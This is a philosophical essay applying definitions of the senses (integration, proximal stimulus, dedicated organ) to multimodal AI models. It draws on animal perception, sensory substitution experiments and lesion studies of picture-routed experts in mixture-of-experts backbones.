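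His alternative is a relational account, in which the senses are a group of information-gathering faculties whose contents jointly influence goals, actions, beliefs and learning, with none in sole control. A bee that sees a promising flower may still veer away because it has detected a predator. If someone always makes coffee before breakfast, her stomach may growl at the smell of coffee alone, because her body has learned to connect the smell with food. The carbon dioxide monitor takes little or no part in such learning.

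Text meets this condition easily. If the washing machine's owner adds that the dryer was also running, that sentence can change what the model concludes from the recording. When Qwen2.5-Omni pointed out that its inputs disagreed, it had to compare the text with its other inputs.

On a strict reading of the condition, text would not be a sense in a text-only model, because it would have no other faculty to combine with. Oddly, adding pictures to the model could then turn text into a sense, even if the model handled text exactly as before. But Matthen says that learning occurs within a sense as well as between senses, which may be enough to avoid this result.

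Besides integration, the definition requires a sense to have transducers, like those in eyes and ears, and processing dedicated to finding out about particular qualities of the stimulus. Matthen adds this requirement to exclude the "number sense", the ability to tell quickly how many things are in a small group. That ability informs beliefs and learning, but no cell responds to number as such. It uses input from other senses and works equally well with flashes and sounds.

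Text fails this second half for much the same reason it fails Keeley's physics condition. One could call the keyboard a transducer, but the processing that follows isn't there to find out about key presses. An important difference from number, though, is that the model doesn't derive typed words from another sense.

### Reading without eyes

People always get words through some other sense, by seeing print, hearing speech or feeling braille. Their understanding of language, like the number sense, works on what those other senses deliver. A model that receives typed text has nothing comparable to eyes or fingers in between. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, therefore lists text perception beside visual and auditory perception as "an entirely separate modality". The paper describes text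 perception as an easier version of reading, because the model doesn't have to find letters and words in an image. It also says that text perception loses information, as other forms of perception do, and that this shows in models' trouble with spelling.

They describe perception from the start as taking in sensory information such as images, audio and text, and their aim is to decide which abilities to test, so their list isn't an argument that text is a sense. But the contrast with human reading is a real difference in design, so one can't dismiss text as a mere product of other senses.

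A user can type a question to a multimodal model, say it aloud, or send a screenshot of it, which the model reads from the image, as people do. The model uses its ability to understand language in all three cases, so a text sense, if there is one, is the typed route into the model rather than that ability.

One argument against counting text as a sense is that text is testimony. Piao and colleagues hold that text can convey only statements, never direct sensory experience. On this view, a model that receives the typed words "the drum is rattling" has only been told about the rattle, while a model with the recording can check for itself. But text can also carry a list of pixel values or a log from a vibration sensor, so the claim is too broad. The argument also treats testimony and sensing as alternatives, when people receive testimony through their senses. A repairer listening to the owner's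 complaint hears it while relying on the owner for the fact that the drum rattles.

Chalmers draws a similar distinction for an imaginary being that receives only language. If someone tells it "I am conscious", it can know at least that it received those words. Whether it also knows that the speaker is conscious depends on how testimony provides knowledge. A model could likewise sense the words and learn about the washing machine by testimony. Someone who denies this has to show that the words themselves reach the model without being sensed, perhaps by what Chalmers calls "linguistic telepathy".

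Xie and Alanwar give a different reason to keep text apart. They compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "rattle" contains no sound. It points to something the listener already knows, which people learned through their senses. A model can therefore learn from text how the entries relate to each other, but not their perceptual content. They also note that human speech carries about 39 bits per second, while human senses take in about a billion.

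The difference in rate needn't carry over to models, since a text token in Apertus 1.5 can carry as many bits as an image token. The comparison with an index is more persuasive. Image codes in that model are arbitrary labels too, but the look of a patch determines its code, while only convention connects the word "rattle" with rattles.

Text might also be classed with thought. Xie and Alanwar point out that models use language as input, as output and as a medium for reasoning. Gemma 4 12B and Apertus 1.5 receive their own words as input as well as the user's, whereas their pictures and sounds come only from outside. People hear their own voices too, so this doesn't disqualify text as a sense. But it fits Chalmers's remark that it is unclear whether to classify such processing as linguistic, sensory or cognitive.

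The lack of a physical stimulus is the most serious of these objections, because it applies whatever the text is about and however the model uses it. A definition that doesn't require one has little ground for excluding text. The table gives the maximum number of senses each definition allows, leaving aside for now whether a shared backbone merges some of them.

| Definition | Text-only model | Model that takes text, pictures and sound |
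|---|---|---|
| Chalmers: any one of the three strands is enough | 1 | 3 |
| Sensory experience is necessary, and the model has none | 0 | 0 |
| Matthen's integration condition alone | 1, if one faculty can form a group | 3 |
| Keeley, or Matthen's full definition, with camera and microphone included | 0 | 2 |
| Keeley, or Matthen's full definition, starting from the files | 0 | 0 |

If text is a sense, the model uses three senses to process the owner's original message, but only two if she sends the question as a screenshot.

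## Applying the proximal stimulus criterion

Macpherson describes a version of the proximal stimulus criterion on which a creature is seeing if and only if electromagnetic waves of 380 to 750 nanometres directly stimulate the organ it perceives with. Hearing would require pressure waves in a medium such as air or water. To apply the criterion to a model, we have to decide how broad a class of stimuli belongs to one sense and where the model's organ is.

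### How broad a stimulus can be

Bees show why the first decision is hard. Their eyes respond to ultraviolet as well as to light that humans can see. If the stimulus for sight is only the light that humans detect, then bees have either sight plus an ultraviolet sense, or a single sense that isn't sight. Most people would rather include ultraviolet in the stimulus and say that bees see. But then it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude the infrared that pit vipers detect, or the rest of the electromagnetic spectrum, since all these waves differ only in wavelength. A creature that detected only radio waves would then be seeing. Macpherson finds that far from obvious, and would first want to know about the creature's sense organ and what its experiences represent.

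Bees have three kinds of receptor, which together cover light on both sides of 380 nanometres and jointly determine how a bee sees a flower. Splitting the stimulus at that wavelength would therefore divide something that the bee's eyes combine. This suggests that physics alone can't determine where one stimulus ends and another begins, and that we also have to look at what receives it. If so, the stimulus criterion depends partly on the organ criterion. Macpherson notes that the organ criterion can also depend on the stimulus criterion, because if we define an eye as whatever detects light, the two criteria become nearly the same.

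The same question could arise for a model. The washing machine's owner might use a thermal camera to look for an overheating bearing. The camera detects infrared and saves an ordinary picture in false colours. This picture reaches the model by sight on the broad definition and by some other sense on the narrow one, although the model processes it exactly as it would a normal photo.

### One message, three boundaries

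The second decision is where to draw the model boundary, which separates the system we are judging from whatever supplies its input. The owner's photo, her voice note of the rattle and her typed line can serve as an example.

If the system includes the user's phone, its proximal stimuli are light on the camera, pressure waves on the microphone and a finger on the screen. The system therefore has three senses by this criterion, or two if text isn't counted as a sense.

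Typed text is an awkward case if the model's senses begin at the user's device. A keyboard responds to mechanical pressure, so the model would have a sense of touch. Most phone screens instead detect how a finger disturbs an electric field, so the same sentence would arrive through something closer to a shark's electric sense. Switching from a keyboard to a phone surely doesn't give the model a different sense, so the text channel probably doesn't begin at the device.

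If the boundary lies at the files, the stimulus is bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255 that a computer stores as a set of electrical states, and nothing physical distinguishes a byte of the photo from a byte of the voice note, so the criterion yields one sense. It also yields one if the boundary lies at the backbone, where every token arrives as an embedding of the same length.

| Model boundary | Photo | Voice note | Typed line | Count |
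|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Light | Pressure waves | Finger on a key or screen | 3, or 2 without text |
| Files | Bytes | Bytes | Bytes | 1 |
| Backbone | Embeddings | Embeddings | Embeddings | 1 |

People hear both speech and drumming, although the two produce very different patterns of pressure waves. Defining stimuli by pattern is therefore not a good way to find three senses at the file boundary, even though the bytes of a photo are arranged differently from those of a recording.

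No boundary is right for every system. Counting built-in cameras as part of a robot is about as reasonable as counting eyes as part of an animal. The case is much weaker for a model that runs in a data centre and the phone that took an uploaded photo, perhaps before the model existed, so the file boundary seems more natural there. The backbone boundary is harder to defend where developers trained an encoder together with the backbone, as in Qwen3-VL, because it leaves out a part built to process pictures. The choice between the file and backbone boundaries matters less in Gemma 4 12B, where little more than a linear projection lies between the file's contents and the backbone.

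### A camera connected to the skin

The boundary problem also arises for people who use tactile-visual sensory substitution, which presents a camera's picture as a pattern of touch. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes tests of one such system by a team that included the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita, one of the technique's inventors. The user sat in a dental chair whose back held 400 small vibrators in a 20-by-20 grid about ten inches square. A television camera stood on a tripod, and each vibrator vibrated 60 times a second whenever its part of the camera's picture was bright.

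Users asked to tell circles, squares and triangles apart were still near chance after 60 trials if they couldn't move the camera and nobody corrected their mistakes. With correction and a camera they could sweep across the shapes, they reached 100 percent by the third block of 18 trials and answered within about a second. Seven people who had been blind from birth each spent more than 40 hours in the chair and practised on about 25 objects, such as a cup and a telephone. A new object could take them 15 minutes to identify, but by its fifth appearance they often needed less than ten seconds. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another.

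Users described sensations on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some ducked when the zoom suddenly enlarged the pattern on their skin.

If the stimulus is light on the camera, these people are seeing. If it is vibration on the skin, they are feeling, and if it is both, they may have a new sense. Macpherson thinks the criterion leaves all three answers open. She proposes recording the camera, the skin and the connection between them, which describes the case well but doesn't determine how many senses these people have.

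White and colleagues also compared two groups who received the same information through different stimuli. An oscilloscope showed the state of the 400 vibrators as a pattern of dots. Six blind people felt the camera's pattern on their backs while six sighted people looked at it on the screen, and both groups judged whether sets of stripes were vertical or horizontal. Together they made one mistake in 480 judgements, and they were almost equally fast. On a harder task, judging which way a checkerboard tilted, the blind group scored 83 percent and the sighted group 97 percent. Since one group used touch and the other used sight, similar information and similar success don't show that two channels are the same sense.

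Models built from an existing language model resemble these users. The backbone of Qwen3-VL could process text before anyone connected a picture encoder to it, just as the users' skin could feel before anyone connected a camera. Someone who says that the users only feel, because the input arrives at the skin, should be inclined to say that the model only takes in something like text, while someone who says that the users see has a reason to trace the model's pictures back to the camera as well. The comparison is weaker for models that learned from pictures and text together from the start.

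### The common-format argument

The best argument for a single channel is that the backbone, the network that produces the answer, receives only embeddings, however the input was processed earlier. On this view, the difference between light and pressure waves can't give the backbone two senses, because it receives neither.

But nerve impulses are a common format too, and a uniform one. In the Nobel lecture *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, Adrian (1932) described how he and a colleague cut down a frog's muscle until it contained only one sense organ, then stretched it and recorded from its nerve fibre. The fibre produced a series of electrical impulses, all the same size. Stretching the muscle further raised their rate from about 10 a second to 50 or more, but not their size. Another researcher had recorded a fairly close copy of this signal from a light receptor in the eye of *Limulus*,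 the horseshoe crab. Anyone who saw only the impulses would have had difficulty telling which fibre was responding to light and which to stretching.

If we drew a person's boundary where the nerves enter the brain, every proximal stimulus would be a nerve impulse, and the criterion would count only one sense. People clearly have more than one, so either that boundary is wrong or the criterion doesn't work there. The same problem arises at the boundary of a model's backbone, where we should expect a count of one whether the model has one sense or several. That count is therefore very weak evidence for a single channel.

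If the signals are so alike, what separates the senses? The physiologist Johannes Müller gave an influential answer in 1840, the doctrine of specific nerve energies. According to *Realism without tears I* (Isaac, 2019), Müller's main evidence was that one cause can produce different kinds of sensation and different causes can produce the same kind. An electric current produces a flash in the eye, a sound in the ear and a taste on the tongue. Pressing on the eye makes people see colours without any light. Müller concluded that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is active, not on what activated it.

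Müller left open whether the difference lay in the nerve itself or in the part of the brain it leads to. Isaac points out that all the evidence Müller gave on this question favours the brain. For example, one patient continued to have visions after losing an eye.

Müller's doctrine answers the common-format argument, but it also counts against the stimulus criterion. When someone presses on her closed eye and sees colours, the stimulus is pressure, so by a strict use of the criterion she isn't using sight. Anyone who relies on Müller to defend several senses in a model is separating them by the routes the signals take rather than by their stimuli, and has to show that the model has such routes.

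### Source markers and separate nerves

A nerve impulse doesn't indicate its source, so the brain identifies the source by which nerve delivers the impulse. A backbone has no fixed position for each type of input, so the 300th token might be part of a photo in one message and a word in the next. Information about a token's source has to come from the token itself or from the tokens around it.

The vocabulary of Apertus 1.5, with its separate rows for words, pictures and sound, comes closest to a set of nerves. However, pictures alone have more than 100,000 rows, and we would need a reason to group them into one sense. Müller's doctrine ran into the same difficulty. The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz revised it to apply to specific fibres instead of whole nerves, as Woodward notes in *Hermann Lotze's critique of Johannes Müller's doctrine of specific sense energies*. On this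 view, according to Isaac, colour vision involves three types of nerve and hearing more than four thousand, each with its own quality. It would be absurd to conclude that people therefore have four thousand senses for sound. Separate rows or fibres can keep signals apart, but something else has to determine which of them belong to the same sense.

The markers that open and close a picture or a recording are less like nerves, because each is just another token that the backbone can learn to use or ignore. One could test their role by placing the photo's embeddings between the markers for sound. If the model then treated the photo as a noise, the markers would be acting like a nerve, much as an electric current in the ear is heard as a sound. If it still described a washing machine, it would be recognising the picture from the embeddings, and the markers would be more like captions. The separate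 processing that Harwath and colleagues found in the early layers of Gemma 4 12B could depend on either the markers or the embeddings.

Even a perfect record of each token's source wouldn't establish that the model has several senses. A person can tell a printed word from a picture of a dog even though she perceives both by sight.

### Pictures that no light produced

The photo discussed so far started as light, but many pictures that models receive did not. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, describe a document-reading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its training data included 10 million charts drawn by plotting software, 5 million computer-drawn chemical formulas and a million geometric figures, all made without a camera.

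If the proximal stimulus has to occur at the device boundary, a computer-generated picture has none, so the model can't be seeing it. Yet the same encoder processes computer-drawn charts and photos of street signs. This problem never arises for people, because they can look at a generated picture only when it is on a screen or on paper, and light from it then reaches their eyes.

Someone who prefers the device boundary could reply that the drawn chart is like the colours people see when they press on their eyes, and that sight is still a sense for light even though other things occasionally trigger it. This is reasonable for a model that mostly receives photos, but less convincing for DeepSeek-OCR. Document data dominated its training, and software can turn a PDF page into an image without a camera, so light may be the unusual stimulus for this model. The file boundary avoids the problem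 because a drawn chart and a photo both arrive as bytes, but audio recordings do too, so this boundary doesn't separate sight from hearing.

### Sound and text as pictures

The owner could also convert the rattle into a spectrogram, a picture that plots time from left to right and pitch from bottom to top, with brightness for loudness. Under the device boundary this counts as hearing, because the process started with pressure waves on a microphone. But a human repairer looking at the same spectrogram would be seeing it, because light would be acting on her eyes. We classify her perception by the last stimulus before her own sense organ, and the microphone is someone else's equipment. If we treat the model the same way, the microphone counts only if it belongs to the model.

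Looking like a picture doesn't make a spectrogram visual either. Whisper, the speech-recognition system whose encoder LongCat-Next uses, first turns sound into a kind of spectrogram. The same grid of numbers could therefore enter one model through its sound encoder and another through its picture encoder. The stimulus at the microphone would be the same in both cases, so even if the models sense the rattle differently, the stimulus criterion can't be used to tell them apart.

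Supplying text as pictures is now practical because one picture token can stand for several text tokens. In *Glyph*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns long documents into page images and gives them to a model that can read pictures. They measure the reduction in tokens as the ratio of text tokens to picture tokens. *Jane Eyre* takes about 240,000 text tokens or about 80,000 picture tokens, a ratio of 3, so the whole novel fits as pictures into a model that accepts at most 128,000 tokens at once.

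Glyph lost little by reading this way. On LongBench, a set of tests on long documents, it averaged 50.56, compared with 47.46 for Qwen3-8B, a text-only model of similar size that received the documents as text. Glyph needed special training for this, including exercises that presented some passages of a document as images and the rest as text. Greater compression does reduce accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-OCR reproduced about 97 percent of a page correctly when each picture token stood for fewer than ten text tokens, but only about 60 percent at twenty.

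Models without such training often do worse with pictures of text than with the text itself. *VTCBench* (2025) found that models reading long text as images generally understood it less well than text-only models did. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes much of the difference to models being far less likely to reason step by step when a question arrives as an image. Light additional training, with no change to the model's design, raised accuracy on images to at least the level of text.

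In a related experiment, *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced parts of a text with pictures of what they described, which lowered the accuracy of every model tested. Pictures use more tokens than the words they replace, so a second test kept the original text and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the text-only result, which rules out the longer input as the main cause of the drop.

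The same content can therefore lead to less accurate answers by one route than by another. Applying the stimulus criterion at the inner boundaries doesn't reveal this difference, because both versions of *Jane Eyre* arrive there as bytes and then as embeddings. Applying it at the device boundary doesn't help either, since the only stimulus may have been the keystrokes of whoever typed in the edition. But the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the two routes are two senses, because people also read bad handwriting less accurately than print and use sight for both. Training that removed the difference wouldn't turn the two routes into one sense either, since someone who reads braille as well as print still uses touch for braille and sight for print.

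## Applying the dedicated organ criterion

The dedicated organ criterion counts touch and sight as two senses because they use different organs. A person reads braille with her fingertips and print with her eyes. The criterion can also separate inputs that the stimulus criterion can't. When a model receives only files, its proximal stimulus is always bytes, but it may have one part dedicated to processing pictures and another to processing sound.

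Macpherson describes a narrow and a wide form of the criterion. In the narrow form, the organ is the part that the stimulus acts on, such as the eye or the receptors in it. In the wide form, it is the whole pathway, including the nerves to the brain and the areas of cortex they reach. In both forms, an organ is dedicated only if evolution, development, design or training has given it the function of taking in one kind of stimulus.

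Under the dedicated organ criterion, having a sense requires more than responding to a stimulus. Keeley explains that biologists speak of "detection" when an animal responds to something by any means, and of "reception" only when it has a dedicated anatomical system for doing so. A soldier in night-vision goggles detects infrared because the goggles convert it into light she can see, but she has no organ for it. Similarly, a text-only model that receives the washing-machine photo as a typed list of colour values may work out something about the photo, but it has no part dedicated to processing pictures.

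### Snakes and rerouted ferrets

By the narrow form, a pit viper's eyes and facial pits are clearly two organs, because the eyes have lenses and the pits don't. According to Keeley, the pits respond best to infrared with a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, and they let the snake pick out objects that differ from the background by as little as 0.01°C. The pits can guide a strike on their own, since snakes still hit their prey after researchers cover or destroy their eyes.

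The wide form gives a less clear answer, because the two pathways meet in the optic tectum, where the snake's maps of warm things and visible things partly overlap. Gray notes that biologists nevertheless count two senses. If they are right, two pathways can meet in shared machinery without becoming one sense, which would support the view that a model with one backbone has several senses. But some of the snake's neurons respond to only one of the two organs, and a backbone may contain nothing comparable.

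In a more extreme case, surgery causes a ferret's eyes to feed the part of the brain that normally handles sound. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, which researchers developed in newborn hamsters and ferrets. They destroyed part of a midbrain region that normally receives nerves from the retina, and cut the fibres carrying signals from the ears to the brain's relay station for hearing. Nerves from the retina then grew into that relay station, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex.

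The rerouted input changed how the auditory cortex developed. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, reported that it formed patches of neurons that respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as the visual cortex does. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested the ferrets' behaviour. They rerouted the input on only one side of the brain, so each ferret also had a normal side for comparison. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the ferrets learned to go left for a light presented to the normal side and right for a sound. When a light was then presented to the rerouted side, they went left, so they treated it as a light.

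Researchers found which route the ferrets were using by lesioning (deliberately destroying) parts of the brain and seeing which abilities were lost. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, recount that destroying the normal visual relay made no significant difference, but destroying the rerouted auditory cortex as well greatly reduced the ferrets' response to light. The ferrets still responded to sound, presumably because the other side of the brain handled it.

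Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual. The test doesn't show this, since it measured which of two trained responses a light produced, and an animal could sort lights from sounds without the experience being like ordinary sight. Makin and Krakauer are also sceptical that the auditory cortex took on a new visual function. Noticing a light doesn't require the newly formed map of line angles, so the cortex may have been doing something generic, such as registering that a signal had arrived. The original team suggested much the same, that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

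Under the narrow form, these ferrets saw the light, because it entered through their eyes. Under a wide form that puts most weight on the cortex, they heard it, which is hard to reconcile with how they behaved. The case counts against judging a sense mainly by where its signals end up. The ferrets also resemble a model whose developers added pictures to a backbone that had previously processed only text. However, the ferrets' auditory cortex had lost its normal input from the ears, while a backbone processes the photo, the rattle and the question together.

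### Encoders, tokenizers and projections

Strictly speaking, a receptor converts light, pressure or some other energy into a signal. In the washing-machine example, only the phone's camera and microphone do that. If the model begins at the file rather than at these devices, the best candidates for organs are the first parts that handle only one type of input.

An encoder is the strongest of these candidates. The one in Qwen3-VL learned from pictures before the Qwen team connected it to a language model. It could also process a spectrogram or any other grid of numbers, but it can still be dedicated to pictures, just as eyes are organs of sight even though they also respond to pressure. A more serious difficulty is that an encoder does much more than a receptor. It compares distant parts of a picture, which the brain does in animals. This makes it closer to an eye together with the first part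 of the visual pathway, so it fits somewhere between the narrow and wide forms.

The trained tokenizers of Apertus 1.5 are just as dedicated, since the one for pictures learned only to turn pixels into codes and back. There is good reason to treat this tokenizer and the backbone as one system, even though a user could convert the washing-machine photo into codes on one computer and send only the codes to a backbone on another. The backbone learned its image codes from this particular tokenizer, and a different tokenizer's codes would be meaningless to it. Someone who counts only the backbone as the model would instead say that the model has no organ for pictures and relies on a separate system's.

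The linear projections of Gemma 4 12B are harder to judge because each does so little, but simplicity alone shouldn't disqualify them. Macpherson mentions that bees have three small, simple eyes on their foreheads as well as two large compound ones, and an organ that registers only brightness would still be an organ. Training also set the picture projection's parameters only for patches of pictures, so the projection is dedicated in the required sense, even though the backbone has to do nearly all the work of recognising what is in the photo.

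A model can learn a lot through such a simple organ. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch with different kinds of image input, including raw patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Models given raw pixels were clearly worse at producing images than those with a good encoder, but only somewhat worse at answering questions about images. The size of the organ is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can use what comes through it.

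If a projection counts as an organ, it is hard to reject a model's embedding table for being too simple. The table also exists to take in one input type, text, and does little more than supply a list of numbers for each token. Someone could still exclude text because it has no physical stimulus of its own, but the organ criterion adds no separate reason to do so.

### One encoder for pictures, video and sound

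One encoder can serve several input types. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sharing Work?*, trained the picture encoder SigLIP-2 further on pictures, video, sound, and video with its soundtrack. The resulting Omni-Encoder uses the same layers and parameters for all four. Each parameter update combined examples of all four kinds to keep the encoder from drifting far toward any one. The training task was to match each input with its text description.

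A network that serves several input types can evidently perform nearly as well as networks that serve only one. Omni-Encoder classified 83.1 percent of the photos in a standard test correctly, compared with 84.1 percent for an earlier picture-only encoder of the same family. It did 3.5 percentage points worse on sketches but 4.8 points better on a set of difficult photos. When it had to find the recording that matched a description, its first choice was right 42.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.7 percent for the best sound-only model. That small lead is weak evidence, because Sun and colleagues adjusted the matching scores for sound and for no other input. They also say that specialised models remain better at long stretches of speech and at fine distinctions between sounds.

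The sharing isn't complete, though, because Omni-Encoder has one small front end for pictures and video and another for sound. The visual front end cuts frames into square patches, while the audio front end moves along a spectrogram in time, keeping all the pitches at each moment together. Sun and colleagues kept them separate because square patches would split up parts of a sound that belong together but can be far apart in pitch, such as a note and its overtones. A washing-machine photo and a recording of the rattle would enter through different front ends and then pass through the same layers.

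Omni-Encoder has two organs if we count its front ends, but only one, dedicated to neither kind of input, if we count the shared network. The example of the human inner ear supports counting the smaller parts. The cochlea, which we hear with, and the semicircular canals, which we balance with, belong to one connected bony structure. Keeley writes that some 19th-century researchers thought the canals were also for hearing. We now count two senses because the structure contains two parts with different functions.

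The table applies the narrow form of the criterion to pictures and sound, and treats the model as beginning at the file. If the embedding table counts as an organ for text, each of the first four rows gains one organ.

| System | Candidate organ for pictures | Candidate organ for sound | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Encoder | None, since it doesn't take sound | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Encoder | A second encoder | 2 |
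| Apertus 1.5 | Trained tokenizer | A second trained tokenizer | 2, or 0 if the model begins at the backbone |
| Gemma 4 12B | Linear projection | A second linear projection | 2, or 0 if a projection is too simple |
| Omni-Encoder | Front end for patches | Front end for spectrograms | 2, or 1 shared organ |

### Looking for pathways inside the backbone

Applying the wide form means following the photo further to see whether the backbone has parts dedicated to pictures. Biologists have faced a similar problem with organs whose purpose they didn't know, and lesions helped them solve it. In the 1820s the physiologist Flourens damaged the semicircular canals of pigeons and rabbits and saw that the animals moved differently. He still believed the canals were for hearing, so he attributed the changes to painful sounds.

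A later experiment was more convincing. Some crustaceans put grains of sand into small sacs in their bodies when they moult, and the physiologist Alois Kreidl gave them iron filings instead. When he switched on a nearby electromagnet, the animals tilted as if gravity had changed direction. Animals with covered eyes could still stay upright, but they tumbled over once they had also lost the sacs, which showed that the sacs were for balance.

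Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, used lesions to look for picture pathways in three models: Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and the 26B version of Gemma 4. Each backbone layer in these models contains many small sub-networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. Qwen3-VL, for example, has 48 layers of 128 experts and uses eight per layer for each token. The router's choices are easy to record, and they show which experts receive pictures and which receive text.

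Ge and colleagues counted an expert e as exclusive to pictures if it met two conditions:

P(e | image) > 10 × P(e | text)

P(e | image) > 1/E

P(e | image) is the share of image tokens' choices in a layer that go to expert e, and P(e | text) is the same share for text tokens. If the router spread tokens evenly across the layer's E experts, each would receive a share of 1/E. To qualify in Qwen3-VL, an expert therefore had to receive more than about 0.8 percent of the image choices, and its share of the text choices had to be less than a tenth of its share of the image choices.

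By this definition, 727 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-VL are exclusive to pictures, as are 144 of 1,664 in Kimi-VL and 123 of 3,840 in Gemma 4. The 727 in Qwen3-VL receive about a quarter of picture choices and 0.6 percent of text choices. One might conclude from these numbers alone that the backbone contains a large visual pathway.

Ge and colleagues then removed all of these experts, so the router had to send each token to its next choices. They tested the models on 600 questions about pictures, 120 from each of five tests, which covered things such as small details, whether an object was present, and text on signs. For comparison, they removed the same number of experts at random from each layer. They also tried removing experts only for image tokens or only for text tokens, which include the question and the answer. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

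| What they removed | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture-exclusive experts, everywhere | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| The same number of random experts | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Picture-exclusive experts, at image tokens only | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Picture-exclusive experts, at text tokens only | −1.0 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Every expert, at image tokens only | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
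| Every expert, at text tokens only | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

Removing the picture-exclusive experts made almost no difference, and in Qwen3-VL it did less harm than removing random experts. Gemma 4 lost 5.8 points on one test, which uses pairs of pictures that the encoder CLIP tends to confuse, but its losses and gains on the other tests could have been due to chance.

These experts were active. They received slightly more of the patches that mattered for a question than of the background, and their outputs were of ordinary size. But other experts could do the same work. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different parts of a system can perform the same function.

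### Where the models depend on their experts

The separate lesions at image and text tokens matter because the same expert can process the photo, the question and the answer. If a model fails after losing an expert at every token, it might have lost the ability to process the photo or the ability to put an answer together. Disabling all experts at the image tokens lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 3 points, while disabling them at the text tokens lowered it by 45.

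A group of 424 experts in Qwen3-VL are among the 16 in each layer that receive the most image tokens, but they also process text. Removing them at image tokens lowered scores on the five tests by 1.7 points. Removing them at text tokens lowered those scores by 34.8 points, and lowered scores on a set of school science questions without pictures by 22. The experts that matter most for Qwen3-VL's answers to questions about pictures therefore also matter for text.

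Reading text in pictures was an exception. When Ge and colleagues turned off every expert at the image tokens, accuracy on questions about text in photos fell by 11.7 points in Qwen3-VL, 16.7 in Kimi-VL and 55 in Gemma 4. So even the two models that could otherwise do without experts at the image tokens needed some of them for this task. Removing only the picture-exclusive experts left Qwen3-VL's score unchanged, so it didn't need those in particular.

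Gemma 4 also lost a lot on the other tests, so it is the best candidate of the three for a backbone that does real visual work. But that work doesn't depend on the 123 experts used almost exclusively for pictures. Ge and colleagues don't know why Gemma 4 differs from the other two models.

### How load balancing creates picture experts

If the models don't need these experts for pictures, load balancing seems to be the reason pictures go to them. Without intervention, a router might send most tokens to a few experts and waste the rest, so developers add some pressure to spread the tokens out. Many inputs contain far more image tokens than text tokens, and the easiest way to keep every expert in use is to send pictures to those that rarely receive text.

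Ge and colleagues tested this explanation directly in Kimi-VL, which balances the load by adding a learned positive or negative adjustment to each expert's score. When they set these adjustments to zero, the number of picture-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, so balancing had created most of the apparent specialists. The model worked about as well without them. No test score changed by more than 5 points, which is within the noise for tests of 120 questions.

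Ge and colleagues also tried an experiment modelled on blindness. In people who lose their sight early, the visual cortex can become active when they read braille. To see whether text would take over the picture experts in the same way, they trained Qwen3-VL further on text alone for 1,200 steps, using several kinds of load balancing. With the milder kinds, the picture experts' share of the text choices rose only from 2.7 percent to between 3.1 and 4.5 percent. A stronger kind raised it to about 11 percent, close to an even share. The model's text didn't improve, and the model still answered questions about pictures roughly as well as before.

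The picture experts also respond to some text. Ge and colleagues gave the models drawings made of typed characters, which reached the picture experts far more often than ordinary captions did. Scrambling the characters so that no shape remained made no difference, so the experts were responding to runs of characters that don't look like language rather than to shapes.

### What the intact encoders leave open

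These lesions can't show that the three models lack a dedicated visual pathway, because Ge and colleagues left the image encoders in place. By the time the washing-machine photo reaches the first expert in Qwen3-VL, the encoder has already compared and combined its patches. The models may be relying on their encoders, just as an animal that could still see after losing part of its cortex might be relying on its eyes and the earlier parts of its visual system.

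The lesions also left attention intact. Attention is the part of each layer that lets one token use information from others, and it can carry information from the photo to the question even when no expert is active at the image tokens. A visual pathway might therefore run through attention instead of the experts. The study counts only against a pathway made of experts that mostly receive pictures.

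The same kind of lesion would be more informative in a model like Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder to do the early processing. If its backbone has a part needed only for pictures, removing that part should do much more harm than it did in the models studied. None of the three models in the study takes in sound, so the study provides no evidence about separate pathways for hearing.

### Separate circuits and neurons

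Other research finds more separation inside the backbone. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which Ge and colleagues cite, Nikankin and colleagues found that models use largely separate circuits (sets of connected parts that together carry out a task) for the picture and text versions of the same task. This doesn't contradict the lesion results, because the circuits were in models without separate experts, and two circuits could run through different neurons of the same expert. But a separate circuit for counting objects in a photo doesn't by itself show that a model has an organ for pictures, since people also use partly different mental steps to count dots and to count the words in a sentence, though they use their eyes for both.

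Tong and colleagues trained a model from scratch on text and pictures together, then labelled each of its experts as text, vision or multimodal according to which tokens the router sent to it. There were many more text experts than vision experts, although training encouraged a balanced load. The early layers consisted mainly of text experts, and vision and multimodal experts became more common in later layers. Tong and colleagues take this to mean that the model first processes each input type separately and then combines them.

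That may be right, but they inferred it from where the tokens went, without removing any experts. The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen3-VL, 983 experts lean strongly towards pictures and 89 towards text, while in Gemma 4 26B the counts are 292 and 521. These counts more likely reflect how each router distributes tokens among experts than how much of each model is devoted to sight, because the two models have similar abilities.

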